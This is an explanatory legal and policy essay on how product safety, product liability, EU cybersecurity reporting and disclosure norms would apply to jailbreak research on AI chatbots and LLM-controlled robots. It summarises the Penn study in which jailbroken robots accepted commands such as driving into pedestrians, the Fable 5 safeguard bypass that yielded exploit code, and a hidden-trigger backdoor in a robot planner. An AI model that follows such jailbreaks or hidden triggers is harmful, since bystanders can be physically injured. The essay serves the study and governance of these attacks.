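# Research on attacks against AI systems: how product safety law, security disclosure and biosecurity would govern it

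## What attack research on AI systems is and why its governance is disputed

Attack research on AI systems finds and demonstrates ways to make an AI model or a robot act against the safety intentions of its maker or user. Most people who do it want the maker to fix the weakness. But a demonstration that convinces the maker will often also help someone who wants to cause harm, and no legislature has settled who should be told about it first. So lawyers and officials rely on rules written for household goods, software and pathogens.

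An early study involving physical machines, *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, 2024), tested three systems that run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. One was Dolphins, a self-driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which the team tested on seven short video clips, not in a car. The others were the Jackal, a wheeled research robot from Clearpath Robotics, and the Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree that anyone could buy. Robey's *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog* gives the Go2's price as $3,500 and up.

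The team set each system seven harmful tasks, such as driving into pedestrians or blocking an emergency exit, and made five attempts at each. Its main attack succeeded in all 35 attempts on each of the three systems. When the researchers asked directly for the harmful action, Dolphins complied 5 times in 35, the Jackal once and the Go2 three times. The safeguards therefore blocked most direct requests, but they took little effort to defeat, since two kinds of crude, hand-written attempt worked at least 30 times in 35 on every system. The perfect scores are not fully comparable, because the Go2, a robot dog, had to carry out the action physically, while Dolphins only had to write a plan for it. The study measured compliance and did not estimate how often someone would get hurt.

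Before releasing the paper, the team sent its findings and a draft to the three manufacturers and to leading AI companies. Wojcik (2024) reports in the university's statement of 17 October 2024, *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*, that the researchers were working with the companies on testing. The team then published the algorithm and worked examples, and Robey announced that the code would follow. Robey and colleagues mention neither a repair nor an agreed waiting period in their note on disclosure.

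The robot dog appeared to run on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about robots on sale today. Research on such attacks has continued. A survey, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), describes a general move from attacks that produce harmful text to attacks that produce harmful actions, and *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) lists several newer attacks of the second kind. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a defense called RoboGuard, built by several of the Penn researchers, which checks a robot's plan against formal safety rules.

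### The terms

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its own model, the AI company Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. Minor jailbreaks only unlock requests that the filters block out of caution, narrow ones unlock a specific harmful behavior, and universal ones unlock a whole class of harmful behavior. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof.

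Whether a command to a robot is dangerous can depend on the robot's surroundings, a complication that chatbots mostly lack. A command to walk forward is harmless in an empty room but dangerous when somebody is standing in the way, whereas instructions for building a bomb are objectionable wherever a chatbot prints them. Robey and colleagues conclude that filtering the words of a command may not be enough, and that robots need physical safety filters that take account of their surroundings.

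"Weakness" is a useful neutral word for what an attack exploits, because the terms "defect" and "vulnerability" have legal consequences. In product law, a defect is a fault that makes a product less safe than the law requires. In security law, a vulnerability is a weakness in a digital product that someone can exploit.

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used both to protect and to harm. An information hazard, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2011, is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Research can be dual-use and still add very little hazard when it spreads, for instance because attackers already know the results.

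The Penn researchers made roughly that case for publishing. They granted that their findings could enable physical harm, and that this worry is perhaps stronger for robots than for chatbots. But they argued that the three systems lacked the reasoning ability to do serious harm without targeted prompting in a specific setting, and that an attacker would need physical access to the Jackal or the Go2. The access argument is only partly convincing, because it covers a stranger who wants to take over someone else's robot dog but not a person who buys one to misuse it. The study's results support a better argument. If crude attempts worked nearly as well as the refined method, publishing the refined method gave attackers little they could not have found themselves.

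### Who finds weaknesses, and whom they can tell

AI developers employ test teams, often called red teams, to attack their own products before others do. Outside researchers also attack these products, including academics at Penn and independent hackers, some of whom work for rewards or reputation. Anthropic has opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where hackers can submit jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. Governments also test AI systems. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards. Sometimes the person who finds a flaw works for another technology company.

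Someone who finds an attack can tell the system's maker, an authority, a group of vetted colleagues, or the public. The Penn team told the makers first and then the public. Events in June 2026 show how different the outcome can be when a government learns of a finding early.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how one could be exploited. The US government learned of their report. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites a single unnamed source for the claim that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among those who raised concerns with senior officials. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and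 from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. It had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

People who knew the case well disagreed about what the Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic called it a borderline case that exposed only routine defensive work, and said that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, denies in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that it was a bypass at all. Her reason is that the researchers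 had asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior government official blamed Anthropic's reaction to the concerns.

The Center for AI Safety makes the best argument for intervening. Anthropic itself had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for general release, so if users can easily get past the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version carries much of the same danger. The argument is sound, but its strength depends on how much a given jailbreak unlocks. The main evidence against alarm came from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play the finding down. Anthropic had shown the report privately to Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it, so nearly everyone else was relying on summaries by interested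 parties. Restricting a finding to a few people may slow attackers, but it also makes the finding hard for outsiders to check.

Anthropic says the industry has no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments therefore have no agreed standard for when to act. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

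### Four claims on the same finding

Product safety law sets rules, enforced by regulators, on what companies may sell and what they must report and correct. For consumer goods in the United States, the regulator is the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Under section 2064 of title 15 of the US Code, a manufacturer, distributor or retailer must inform the Commission immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial risk of injury. The CPSC takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours of obtaining the information, even if nobody has been hurt. After a hearing, the Commission can order the company to stop distribution, warn the public, and repair, replace or refund the product. The duty to report does not apply to outside researchers, so the Penn team did not have to report to the Commission. The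 law also keeps most reports confidential unless the Commission takes certain formal steps or the manufacturer consents, so a report does not necessarily make the danger public.

Product liability law lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from its maker. It overlaps with product safety law, since both concern defects, and people often confuse the two. Suppose a passer-by talks a robot dog into charging at a child, who is injured. Under safety law, a regulator acting for the public could have intervened months earlier and ordered a repair of every unit sold. Under liability law, the family sues after the injury, and a court looks at what happened and can award money even if the company had satisfied the regulator.

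Knowledge also has a different role in the lawsuit, where it can be used to prove fault. Under negligence rules the family must show that the maker failed to take reasonable care, and a test report in the maker's files from before the accident is strong evidence that it knew of the danger or should have known. Even where the law does not require fault, lawyers can use such a report to argue that the danger was foreseeable. This gives a company that fears being sued a reason to test less or write less down.

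Both law and custom govern computer security. Laws restrict breaking into other people's systems, and some require makers of digital products to deal with vulnerabilities. The custom is called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a vulnerability tells the maker first and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. This assumes that the maker should know first because the maker is the one who can repair it.

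That last step is less certain with AI models. Transluce, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, but its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* counts a weakness as one only if a specific and feasible technical fix exists. It puts most problems with a model's behavior and safeguards in a separate category. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Moussouris argues that nobody can meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt makes the model worse for defenders. The problem with Dolphins is simpler, because it is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. A warning to NVIDIA does nothing for the copies that other people already have.

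Biosecurity review comes from research on dangerous pathogens. Funders and institutions review some experiments before they begin, and may ask the scientists to change the work or leave details out of the published paper. The assumption is that people may have to withhold some true and useful knowledge, or share it only with vetted colleagues, because a vaccine can take years and the human body can't be patched like software. Many security researchers start from the opposite assumption. Robey writes, "Designing robust defenses requires identifying strong attacks." He points to chatbots, whose best defenses rely on data from earlier jailbreaks. Whether robots are closer to chatbots or to pathogens in this respect depends a good deal on how quickly makers can repair robots already in people's homes.

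The Penn draft would have raised all of these claims at once on reaching Unitree. Reporting promptly to a regulator might later help an injured person's lawyer. The custom of telling the maker first doesn't help other owners of the same robot if the maker then does nothing. A biosecurity reviewer might have wanted the worked examples removed from the paper altogether. It is also unclear who "the maker" is. Unitree built the robot dog, but its replies come from OpenAI's model. Robey and colleagues suspect that robot companies lack the means to retrain such a model, and that the model's developer may see little reason to do it for one customer's robot.

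Is a finding like this legally proof of a defect, a vulnerability, or only an account of how a bad user might misuse a sound product? Who has to act on it, and how soon? Should the state, or anyone else, be able to stop the researchers from publishing it?

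## Whether a successful attack shows a defect, a vulnerability or misuse

The Penn researchers got a robot dog to accept dangerous commands. That does not by itself show that the robot was defective, because the law lets companies sell many products that can hurt people. Defect, vulnerability and misuse can also overlap, since one attack may exploit a vulnerability in a defective product and still count as misuse by the attacker.

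### What makes a product defective

In 16 C.F.R. § 1115.4, the Consumer Product Safety Commission explains what it means by a defect. It starts from the dictionary sense, which is any flaw that makes a thing weak or unfit for its function. A defect can result from a manufacturing error, as when an appliance's casing carries full voltage. It can also lie in the design, even if the factory followed it perfectly, or in the warnings or instructions.

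The Commission's examples are more useful than the definition. A garage exhaust fan advertised as switching on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level is defective if it fails to do so, even if nobody knows why, because users rely on it. A power tool sold without adequate instructions and warnings is defective if a foreseeable misuse could injure someone as a result, even if nobody has reported an injury. A knife can also cause serious injury, but its sharpness is not a defect, because it has to be sharp to work and its usefulness outweighs the risk.

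For cases in between, the Commission weighs how useful and necessary the product is, what injury it could cause and to whom, how obvious the danger is, and whether warnings reduce it. It also considers the role of consumer misuse, how foreseeable that misuse was, its own experience and past court decisions. It has no formula for combining these factors. The definition applies only to the Commission's statute, so a court hearing an injury claim need not follow it.

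The main product liability law for injury claims in Europe is the European Union's new *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which expressly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made that date one day earlier. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Under Article 7 of the new directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect.

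A court has to consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any recall. Some of the listed circumstances fit AI closely, including a product's ability to go on learning after sale, the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it, and safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. The court also considers a product's failure to prevent damage if that is its whole purpose. A company that sold a jailbreak filter for robots as a safety product would therefore be in much the same position as the maker of the exhaust fan. Releasing an improved version does not by itself make the old one defective, so a maker can repair a weakness without conceding that the earlier version was defective.

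The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) state that a product's safety is judged by what the public at large may expect, including bystanders as well as buyers. They also state that a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, so a robot maker could not avoid liability just by printing in the manual that the robot may follow harmful orders.

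The European text is hardest to apply to jailbreaks on the question of misuse. According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behavior of children. A further recital, on when a court may presume a defect, refers to use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". It is now predictable that someone will trick an AI system into hurting a stranger, but doing so is hardly lawful. The American commission's factors do not require the misuse to be lawful. It is unclear how much weight European judges will give to the word "lawful", and the outcome of many claims about jailbreaks could depend on it.

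### What makes a weakness a vulnerability

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for products with digital elements, meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or network. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. European law defines a cyber threat as any potential event or action that could harm information systems, their users or other people. Under these definitions, a trick that makes a robot strike someone probably exploits a vulnerability. Identifying a vulnerability doesn't require weighing the product's usefulness against its risk, so a product can have many vulnerabilities without being defective.

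A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions. It is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The second term matters most for reporting deadlines.

The permission condition has odd results for AI. A man who jailbreaks his own robot dog has the owner's permission because he is the owner, so his attack is not active exploitation even if he is malicious. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot running on a company's servers arguably lacks permission. A university team's demonstration is not active exploitation because the team isn't malicious. The Act also excludes products covered by the EU's separate rules for motor vehicles and medical devices.

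A vulnerability can make a product defective. The recitals to the European Union's product liability law give the example of a product that does not meet safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. The injured person would have to show that the vulnerability made the product less safe than the public is entitled to expect, not just that it existed.

### When somebody else carries out the attack

Makers often respond to claims for damage by blaming the attacker. Under Article 13 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a maker remains fully liable to the injured person even if a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. National law may let the maker recover money from the attacker afterwards, but the victim does not have to wait for that.

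This rule applies only once the claimant has established a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, though the directive's evidence rules can make those easier to prove. If a hacker breaks into a reasonably secure robot through extraordinary effort, the robot may not have been defective, in which case the maker owes nothing under the directive. A court may also reduce the award if the victim was at fault, for instance by negligently failing to install an update that would have prevented the injury.

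American defendants can still base their defense mainly on the attacker's crime. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a woman's suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. This is a party's argument rather than a ruling, but if an argument of this kind succeeds, it defeats the whole claim.

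### Whether AI software is a product at all

The European Union's new product liability directive largely settles what counts as a product. AI systems are products under the directive whether they run on the buyer's device or in the cloud, but information is not. In the United States, judges are deciding the question case by case.

The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character A.I., an app whose chatbots play fictional characters and other roles, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the app was a service, so product liability law did not apply. Judge Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. But Garcia had also complained about design choices, for example that the app did not confirm users' ages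 or let them exclude indecent content. The judge held that the app was a product where the claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She relied partly on an earlier Florida case, in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver.

The decision is well known but has limited authority, because the judge was only deciding whether to dismiss the case. She had to take Garcia's allegations as true, and nobody had proved a defect. In July 2025 the court refused to certify an appeal, according to the National Law Review. The case later settled, so no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

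Lawyers disagree about how broadly it applies. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a practitioner guide, presents it as confirmation that courts are extending their design-centered reasoning about social media to AI. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, expresses more doubt that courts will extend strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to language models.

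In February 2026 a California court grouped a dozen suits against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the title is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, courts have not decided whether product liability covers the features of social media platforms. A California jury found against Meta and YouTube in March 2026, but for negligence, which does not require the platform to be a product.

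Congress could end the uncertainty by passing the AI LEAD Act. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. Senators Hawley and Durbin introduced it in September 2025. It was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page *AI LEAD Act*.

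Much of this doubt disappears when the software controls a physical object such as a robot dog, because explaining how the robot knocked someone over requires no theory of expression. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted in passing that Florida extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976.

### Why Transluce asks whether a fix exists

Evaluators who find weaknesses need categories to decide whom to tell. Transluce classes a weakness as a security vulnerability only if it can feasibly be fixed, people widely agree that it is undesirable, and malicious actors could soon use it to do concrete harm. Ordinary software holes generally qualify, as do a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks and those that unlock help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Transluce calls most other problems, such as flattery, deception and hate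 speech, behavioral flaws, and decides case by case whether to warn the developer about them before publishing.

Making a fix part of the definition seems reasonable, even though a flaw that nobody can fix is no less dangerous. The category determines whether the developer is told before the public, and the main benefit of a private warning is time for repair. If the problem is an unsolved scientific one, secrecy may only keep customers from choosing a safer product. Transluce recognizes that the lack of a fix can also be a reason to reveal less. It may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for open-weight models, which nobody can reliably patch.

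The same test would be a poor measure of danger, because a developer could move a serious weakness into the milder category by declaring it unsolvable. The Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a vulnerability does not require the weakness to be solvable, so the same weakness can be a vulnerability under the Act and a behavioral flaw in Transluce's terms.

Universal jailbreaks are hard to classify under this test. Transluce lists them among the security vulnerabilities, which implies that developers can fix them, while Anthropic thinks probably no model can be fully jailbreak-proof. Both can be right, because a developer may block one technique, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report, and remain vulnerable to others.

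### Four attacks under these definitions

Suppose somebody uses a jailbreak to make a robot dog charge at a person. The robot must be able to move to be useful, just as a knife must be sharp. But the owner loses almost nothing if the robot refuses to charge at a child, so usefulness does little to excuse the risk that it will obey such an order. Bystanders cannot see the danger and have not read the manual. After years of published jailbreaks, the maker can hardly call the misuse unforeseeable. Under the Commission's factors, this is a fairly strong case for a defect.

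In Europe more would depend on who gave the order, even though the same words could produce the same movement in each case. The recitals already mention children's behavior as foreseeable, which could include a child teasing the robot into knocking over a playmate. A stranger who hijacks somebody else's robot is in the position of the hacker, and his guilt does not reduce the maker's liability for a defect. But if the owner deliberately sets the robot on a neighbor, a court might well treat this as misuse, like attacking someone with a knife.

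The European directive also helps identify "the maker" when Unitree builds the robot and OpenAI's model supplies its replies. Its recitals list a voice-assistant service that controls a product among the services that can count as components. If Unitree built OpenAI's service into the robot or agreed to its use, and the service made the robot defective, the victim could claim compensation for the full damage from either company. OpenAI would have a defense if the fault lay in the robot's design or in Unitree's instructions to OpenAI. That defense is plausible for a general-purpose text model that another company connected to a robot.

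A chatbot that gives out weapon instructions fits product law less well. Information is not a product in Europe, and American courts generally take a similar view, so a victim's lawyer would have to argue that the weak safeguard was a design defect, much as Garcia did with the missing age checks. The lawyer would also have to show that the defect caused the injury, which is hard if the attacker could have found the same instructions in a library. Someone who extracts instructions to build a weapon is very different from the distracted machine operator in the recitals, so a court would probably treat most such cases as criminal misuse. Transluce could instead treat the jailbreak as a security vulnerability, provided the developer could block it. The developer may therefore have good reason to fix it urgently even if no court would call it a defect.

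The position changes again if a user downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards. The European Union's directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a robot company builds a model supplied this way into a product it sells, the company is liable for the model's defects and the developer is not. But a free download can still be part of a commercial activity, and some open-weight licenses may be too restrictive to count as open source, so a large company that gives away its weights cannot assume it is exempt.

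Where the directive applies, someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it to commercial use is liable as a manufacturer. That seems to describe a firm that removes a model's safeguards and sells the result. But where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial only if the original maker did not foresee it in its initial risk assessment. Read literally, this could deny the benefit of the rule to a careful developer who recorded that users would remove the safeguards, while preserving it for a careless one who did not. A private person who removes the safeguards for his own use does not become a manufacturer, because the rule covers only commercial supply and use.

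The developer's better argument is that the model was not defective when it left the developer's control. A claimant could reply that safeguards anyone can remove in an afternoon were inadequate from the start. In Florida, a negligence claim would face a further obstacle, because the defendant must have been in a position to control the risk, and a developer cannot control copies on other people's machines. Such an attack is most naturally described as misuse by the person who removed the safeguards, unless courts decide that the public may expect safeguards to survive tampering.

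In October 2026, researchers at Binghamton University studied a different threat, in which a supplier plants a hidden trigger in the software that plans a robot's actions. The planner behaves normally until the trigger appears, so the robot can be dangerous even if its owner does everything right. For the robot's manufacturer, this case resembles the appliance with the electrified casing, because the product is not in the form its maker intended. The trigger is plainly also a vulnerability, and replacing the planner may be a feasible fix.

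European law would make the deceived manufacturer liable along with the supplier, since manufacturers are responsible for defects in the components they build in. The manufacturer could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. Proving that it did not know about the defect would not be enough. Attack research therefore directly affects liability, because once researchers publish a reliable way to detect such triggers, manufacturers cannot easily claim that a trigger of that kind was undiscoverable.

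### Is every jailbreak a defect?

The robot dog might suggest a general rule. A short argument leads to the conclusion that every jailbreak reveals a defect:

1. A model's safeguards are part of its design.
2. A jailbreak makes the safeguards fail.
3. A product is defective if a safety feature fails when people rely on it.
4. The user's bad intentions make no difference, because makers know that people will attempt jailbreaks.

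Premise 1 is sound, and it agrees with how Judge Conway separated an app's design from its content. Premise 2 is true almost by definition, but it covers trivial failures as well as serious ones. Many of the jailbreaks Anthropic calls minor are harmless, and a failure that puts nobody at risk is not a defect as the Commission uses the term.

Premise 3 relies on the comparison with the exhaust fan, whose only purpose is to remove fumes. A chatbot has many other uses, and the Commission would weigh them. Sometimes the dangerous ability is also the useful one, as Moussouris argued about Fable 5, and then it looks a lot like the blade of the knife. Premise 4 relies on foreseeability, which is only one factor in the American test, and the European recitals may not cover deliberate crime.

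A broader objection to treating every jailbreak as evidence of a defect is that no known model resists all attacks. Every model on the market would then be defective, and a regulator could no longer use that label to decide which ones to recall. It is also not obvious that the public can be entitled to a degree of safety that nobody knows how to provide. This objection defeats the claim that every jailbreak reveals a defect, but it doesn't establish that none do, as developers have an interest in arguing.

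The law can treat a product as defective even if nobody can remove its danger. The Consumer Product Safety Commission gives the example of a kite made of material that conducts electricity, which can electrocute its user if it touches a power line. The material also makes the kite beautiful, so no designer could remove the hazard and keep everything buyers like about it, but the Commission still calls it a design defect. The European defense for undiscoverable defects does not help developers either. It excuses a maker who could not have found the problem, but not one who found it and could not solve it, and jailbreaks are already well known.

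The objection also leaves out how much effort an attack takes. A determined expert can eventually defeat any safeguard, but that is a poor excuse for a safeguard that fails against crude attempts, as those on the Penn team's three systems did. Those systems are old, but the point applies to any product whose safeguards are much weaker than its competitors'.

Finally, the objection is about models, but a court or regulator judges the whole product. A robot maker that cannot stop the language model from accepting a bad command can still limit the robot's speed near people, or check the robot's plan against fixed safety rules before it moves, as RoboGuard does. If a measure like that would have prevented the injury at little cost, the maker cannot excuse leaving it out by pointing out that every language model can be jailbroken.

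## When a maker must report a weakness to a regulator

A maker may have to tell a regulator about a weakness long before any court decides whether its product is defective. In the United States, this duty starts when the maker has good reason to think the product is dangerous, even if its only evidence is a test in its own laboratory. Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, it starts when an attacker uses the weakness. A company could therefore have one day to report a test result to a US regulator without having to report it to any European security authority.

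### What an American maker must report

The 24-hour duty comes from section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act. It applies to importers as well as domestic manufacturers, so a company that imports Unitree's robot dogs has its own duty to report. A firm must report a defect that could create a substantial hazard, an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, and any product that breaks a mandatory safety rule or a voluntary standard on which the Commission has formally relied. The most likely grounds for reporting a jailbreak are a defect or an unreasonable risk, because neither requires an existing standard for jailbreaks.

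The thresholds for reporting are low. Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's rules, even one defective product can be a substantial hazard if the possible injury is serious. Serious injuries include fractures, concussions, cuts that need stitches, and any injury that keeps a person out of school or work for more than a day. A robot dog could cause any of these by knocking over a child.

A firm decides whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing the usefulness of the product, or of the feature that causes the risk, against the likelihood and severity of injury. It also considers alternative designs and whether anyone can feasibly eliminate the risk. A maker that has already limited its robot's speed could argue that the remaining risk is reasonable because nobody knows how to fix the language model. This argument is less persuasive if the Commission treats the weakness as a defect,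 because a hazard that nobody can remove can still be a defect, as with the conductive kite.

The Commission lists evidence that firms must evaluate before an injury occurs, including test reports, expert reports, quality-control data, customer complaints, lawsuits and scientific studies. Results from an independent laboratory and relevant information from outside the United States also count. No item on the list automatically triggers a report, so the firm has to ask whether a reasonable person could conclude from the evidence that the product is dangerous.

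Safety-related design changes are also on the list, so a maker that quietly rewrites its robot's software after a test creates more evidence to evaluate. The rules exempt a maker from reporting only if it actually knows that the Commission already has adequate information, so repairing a weakness before the reporting deadline does not exempt it.

The Commission urges firms to report when in doubt. A firm can deny any defect in the report, but an injured person's lawyer may still try to use the report in court.

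### Imputed knowledge

In a large company, the engineer who defeats a robot's safeguards is rarely the person who files reports with the government. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *16 CFR 1115.11* (1978) addresses this through imputed knowledge, which means treating the firm as knowing certain things whether or not its managers know them. A firm is treated as having reportable information once that information reaches an official or employee who can reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance. It is also treated as knowing whatever a reasonable person in its position would know, including anything it would have learned by taking due care to check complaints and other claims.

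An engineer on a company's red team would almost certainly count as such an employee, because the job is to recognize dangerous behavior. A receptionist who opens an email from a university might not, but the company would then have to explain why nobody with more expertise read it.

The rule is harder on a maker that ignores evidence of a weakness than on one that has run no tests and received no complaints. Suppose a research group sends a maker a video of the maker's robot charging at a dummy. A careful firm would try to reproduce the result, and the Commission can treat the maker as knowing what that test would have shown, even if nobody ran it. A regulator could still fault a maker that ran no tests by arguing that any reasonable robot maker now tests for jailbreaks, but the rule does not state this outright.

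### How long an American maker has

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 an engineer at a company that sells home robots shows that a spoken command can make the robot strike a person. The Commission leaves weekends and holidays out of all its time periods, and that month has no federal holidays. If the finding needs investigation, the company's longest ordinary timetable is as follows:

1. The finding has up to five working days to reach the chief executive or the employee responsible for reporting, which means Monday 8 March.
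2. The company has up to ten more working days to investigate, until Monday 22 March, unless it can show that a longer period is reasonable.
3. It then has 24 hours to report, which makes the report due on Tuesday 23 March.

A company may not get all that time. The 24 hours begin as soon as it has information that reasonably supports a reportable conclusion, which may be on the second day of the investigation. If the test leaves nothing to investigate, the company doesn't get the ten days. If the employee responsible for reporting also watched the test, it doesn't get the five days either, because the Commission attributes that person's knowledge to the company at once. The report would then be due on Tuesday 2 March.

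Investigating slowly doesn't help either. After ten days, the Commission treats the company as having considered everything that a diligent investigation would have uncovered.

Whether a maker must report a weakness depends largely on how clear the result is. A robot that strikes a dummy every time it hears an ordinary sentence is close to a clear case for reporting. If an expert with access to the robot's internal software succeeded only once in several hundred attempts, the company would have a better reason to investigate before reporting, to find out whether the attack could work in somebody's home.

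The initial report can be brief. The company identifies the product and its maker, describes the possible defect and the risk of injury, and names the person reporting. It can report by telephone if it confirms the report in writing within 48 hours.

A full report follows, with the number of units sold, the planned repair and what the company will tell buyers. It must also give a chronological account, starting with the first information that led to the report. In this example that is the test on 1 March, so a company that waited until May would have to document its own delay. The Commission can seek sanctions against firms that break the reporting rules, and its staff look favorably on prompt reporting when they consider a firm's plan to correct the problem.

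### The same test under the Cyber Resilience Act

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must report an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or a severe incident that affects the product's security. This duty began on 11 September 2026, while most of the Act's other obligations apply only from 11 December 2027. The duty also covers products that were already on the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026).

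On 1 March the robot company has neither. Its engineer is not a malicious actor, and nobody has attacked a customer. Under Recital 68 of the European Union's Act, makers should not have to report vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing or investigation. A recital helps explain a law and doesn't create or remove duties by itself. But this one is consistent with the Act's definition of active exploitation, so a court would have little reason to read the duty more widely.

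The definition of a severe incident is less clear. The recital describes an incident in the maker's own development, production or maintenance processes that increases the risk to users, such as an attacker slipping malicious code into the channel that delivers security updates. A jailbreak that employees carry out on a test robot does not resemble this. Read alone, the definition might still seem to cover a successful jailbreak in a laboratory, because it includes incidents that are merely capable of harming a product's ability to protect important functions.

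Suppose that on Wednesday 14 April a customer writes that a stranger shouted a command through her window and her robot hit her. The company must assess the complaint immediately. According to the European Commission's *CRA draft guidance* of March 2026, a maker becomes aware of active exploitation when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that exploitation is happening. The final version uses the same test, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act.

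If the company reaches that certainty at 10 a.m. on Friday 16 April, it must send an early warning by 10 a.m. on Saturday, because the Act's reporting article makes no exception for weekends. A fuller notification is due by 10 a.m. on Monday, 72 hours after the company became aware. If it releases a fix on 30 April, its final report is due 14 days later, on 14 May. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification, whether or not a fix exists.

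The early warning need include little more than the countries where the company knows the robot is on sale. The 72-hour notification describes in general terms how the attack works and what users can do about it. The final report adds the severity of the vulnerability, details of the fix and any information about the attacker.

If nobody finds a fix or a partial remedy, the 14 days never begin. The national authority can ask for interim reports, but the Act sets no deadline for a complete report on a jailbreak that the maker can't block.

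The maker must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and how to protect themselves. If it doesn't tell them in time, the national authority can. Under the draft guidance, if wider publication would help attackers, the maker may give the details only to the customers concerned.

### When a European maker becomes aware

The European test of awareness is more lenient than the American rule on imputed knowledge, because neither the Act's reporting article nor the draft guidance treats a firm as knowing what a more careful firm would have discovered. The draft calls for a prompt initial assessment but sets no maximum number of days. A customer complaint obliges the maker to start its assessment, and the 24 hours run from when the assessment produces reasonable certainty. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, is less exact when it warns that a complaint or a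 media report can start the clock.

The guidance is not binding. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* describes the July text as approved but awaiting formal adoption, which will follow once every language version is ready. National regulators will probably follow the guidance anyway. They may find it hard to check when a maker became aware of exploitation, though, because the official reporting platform did not record this when it opened. A careful company will keep its own dated record of the assessment.

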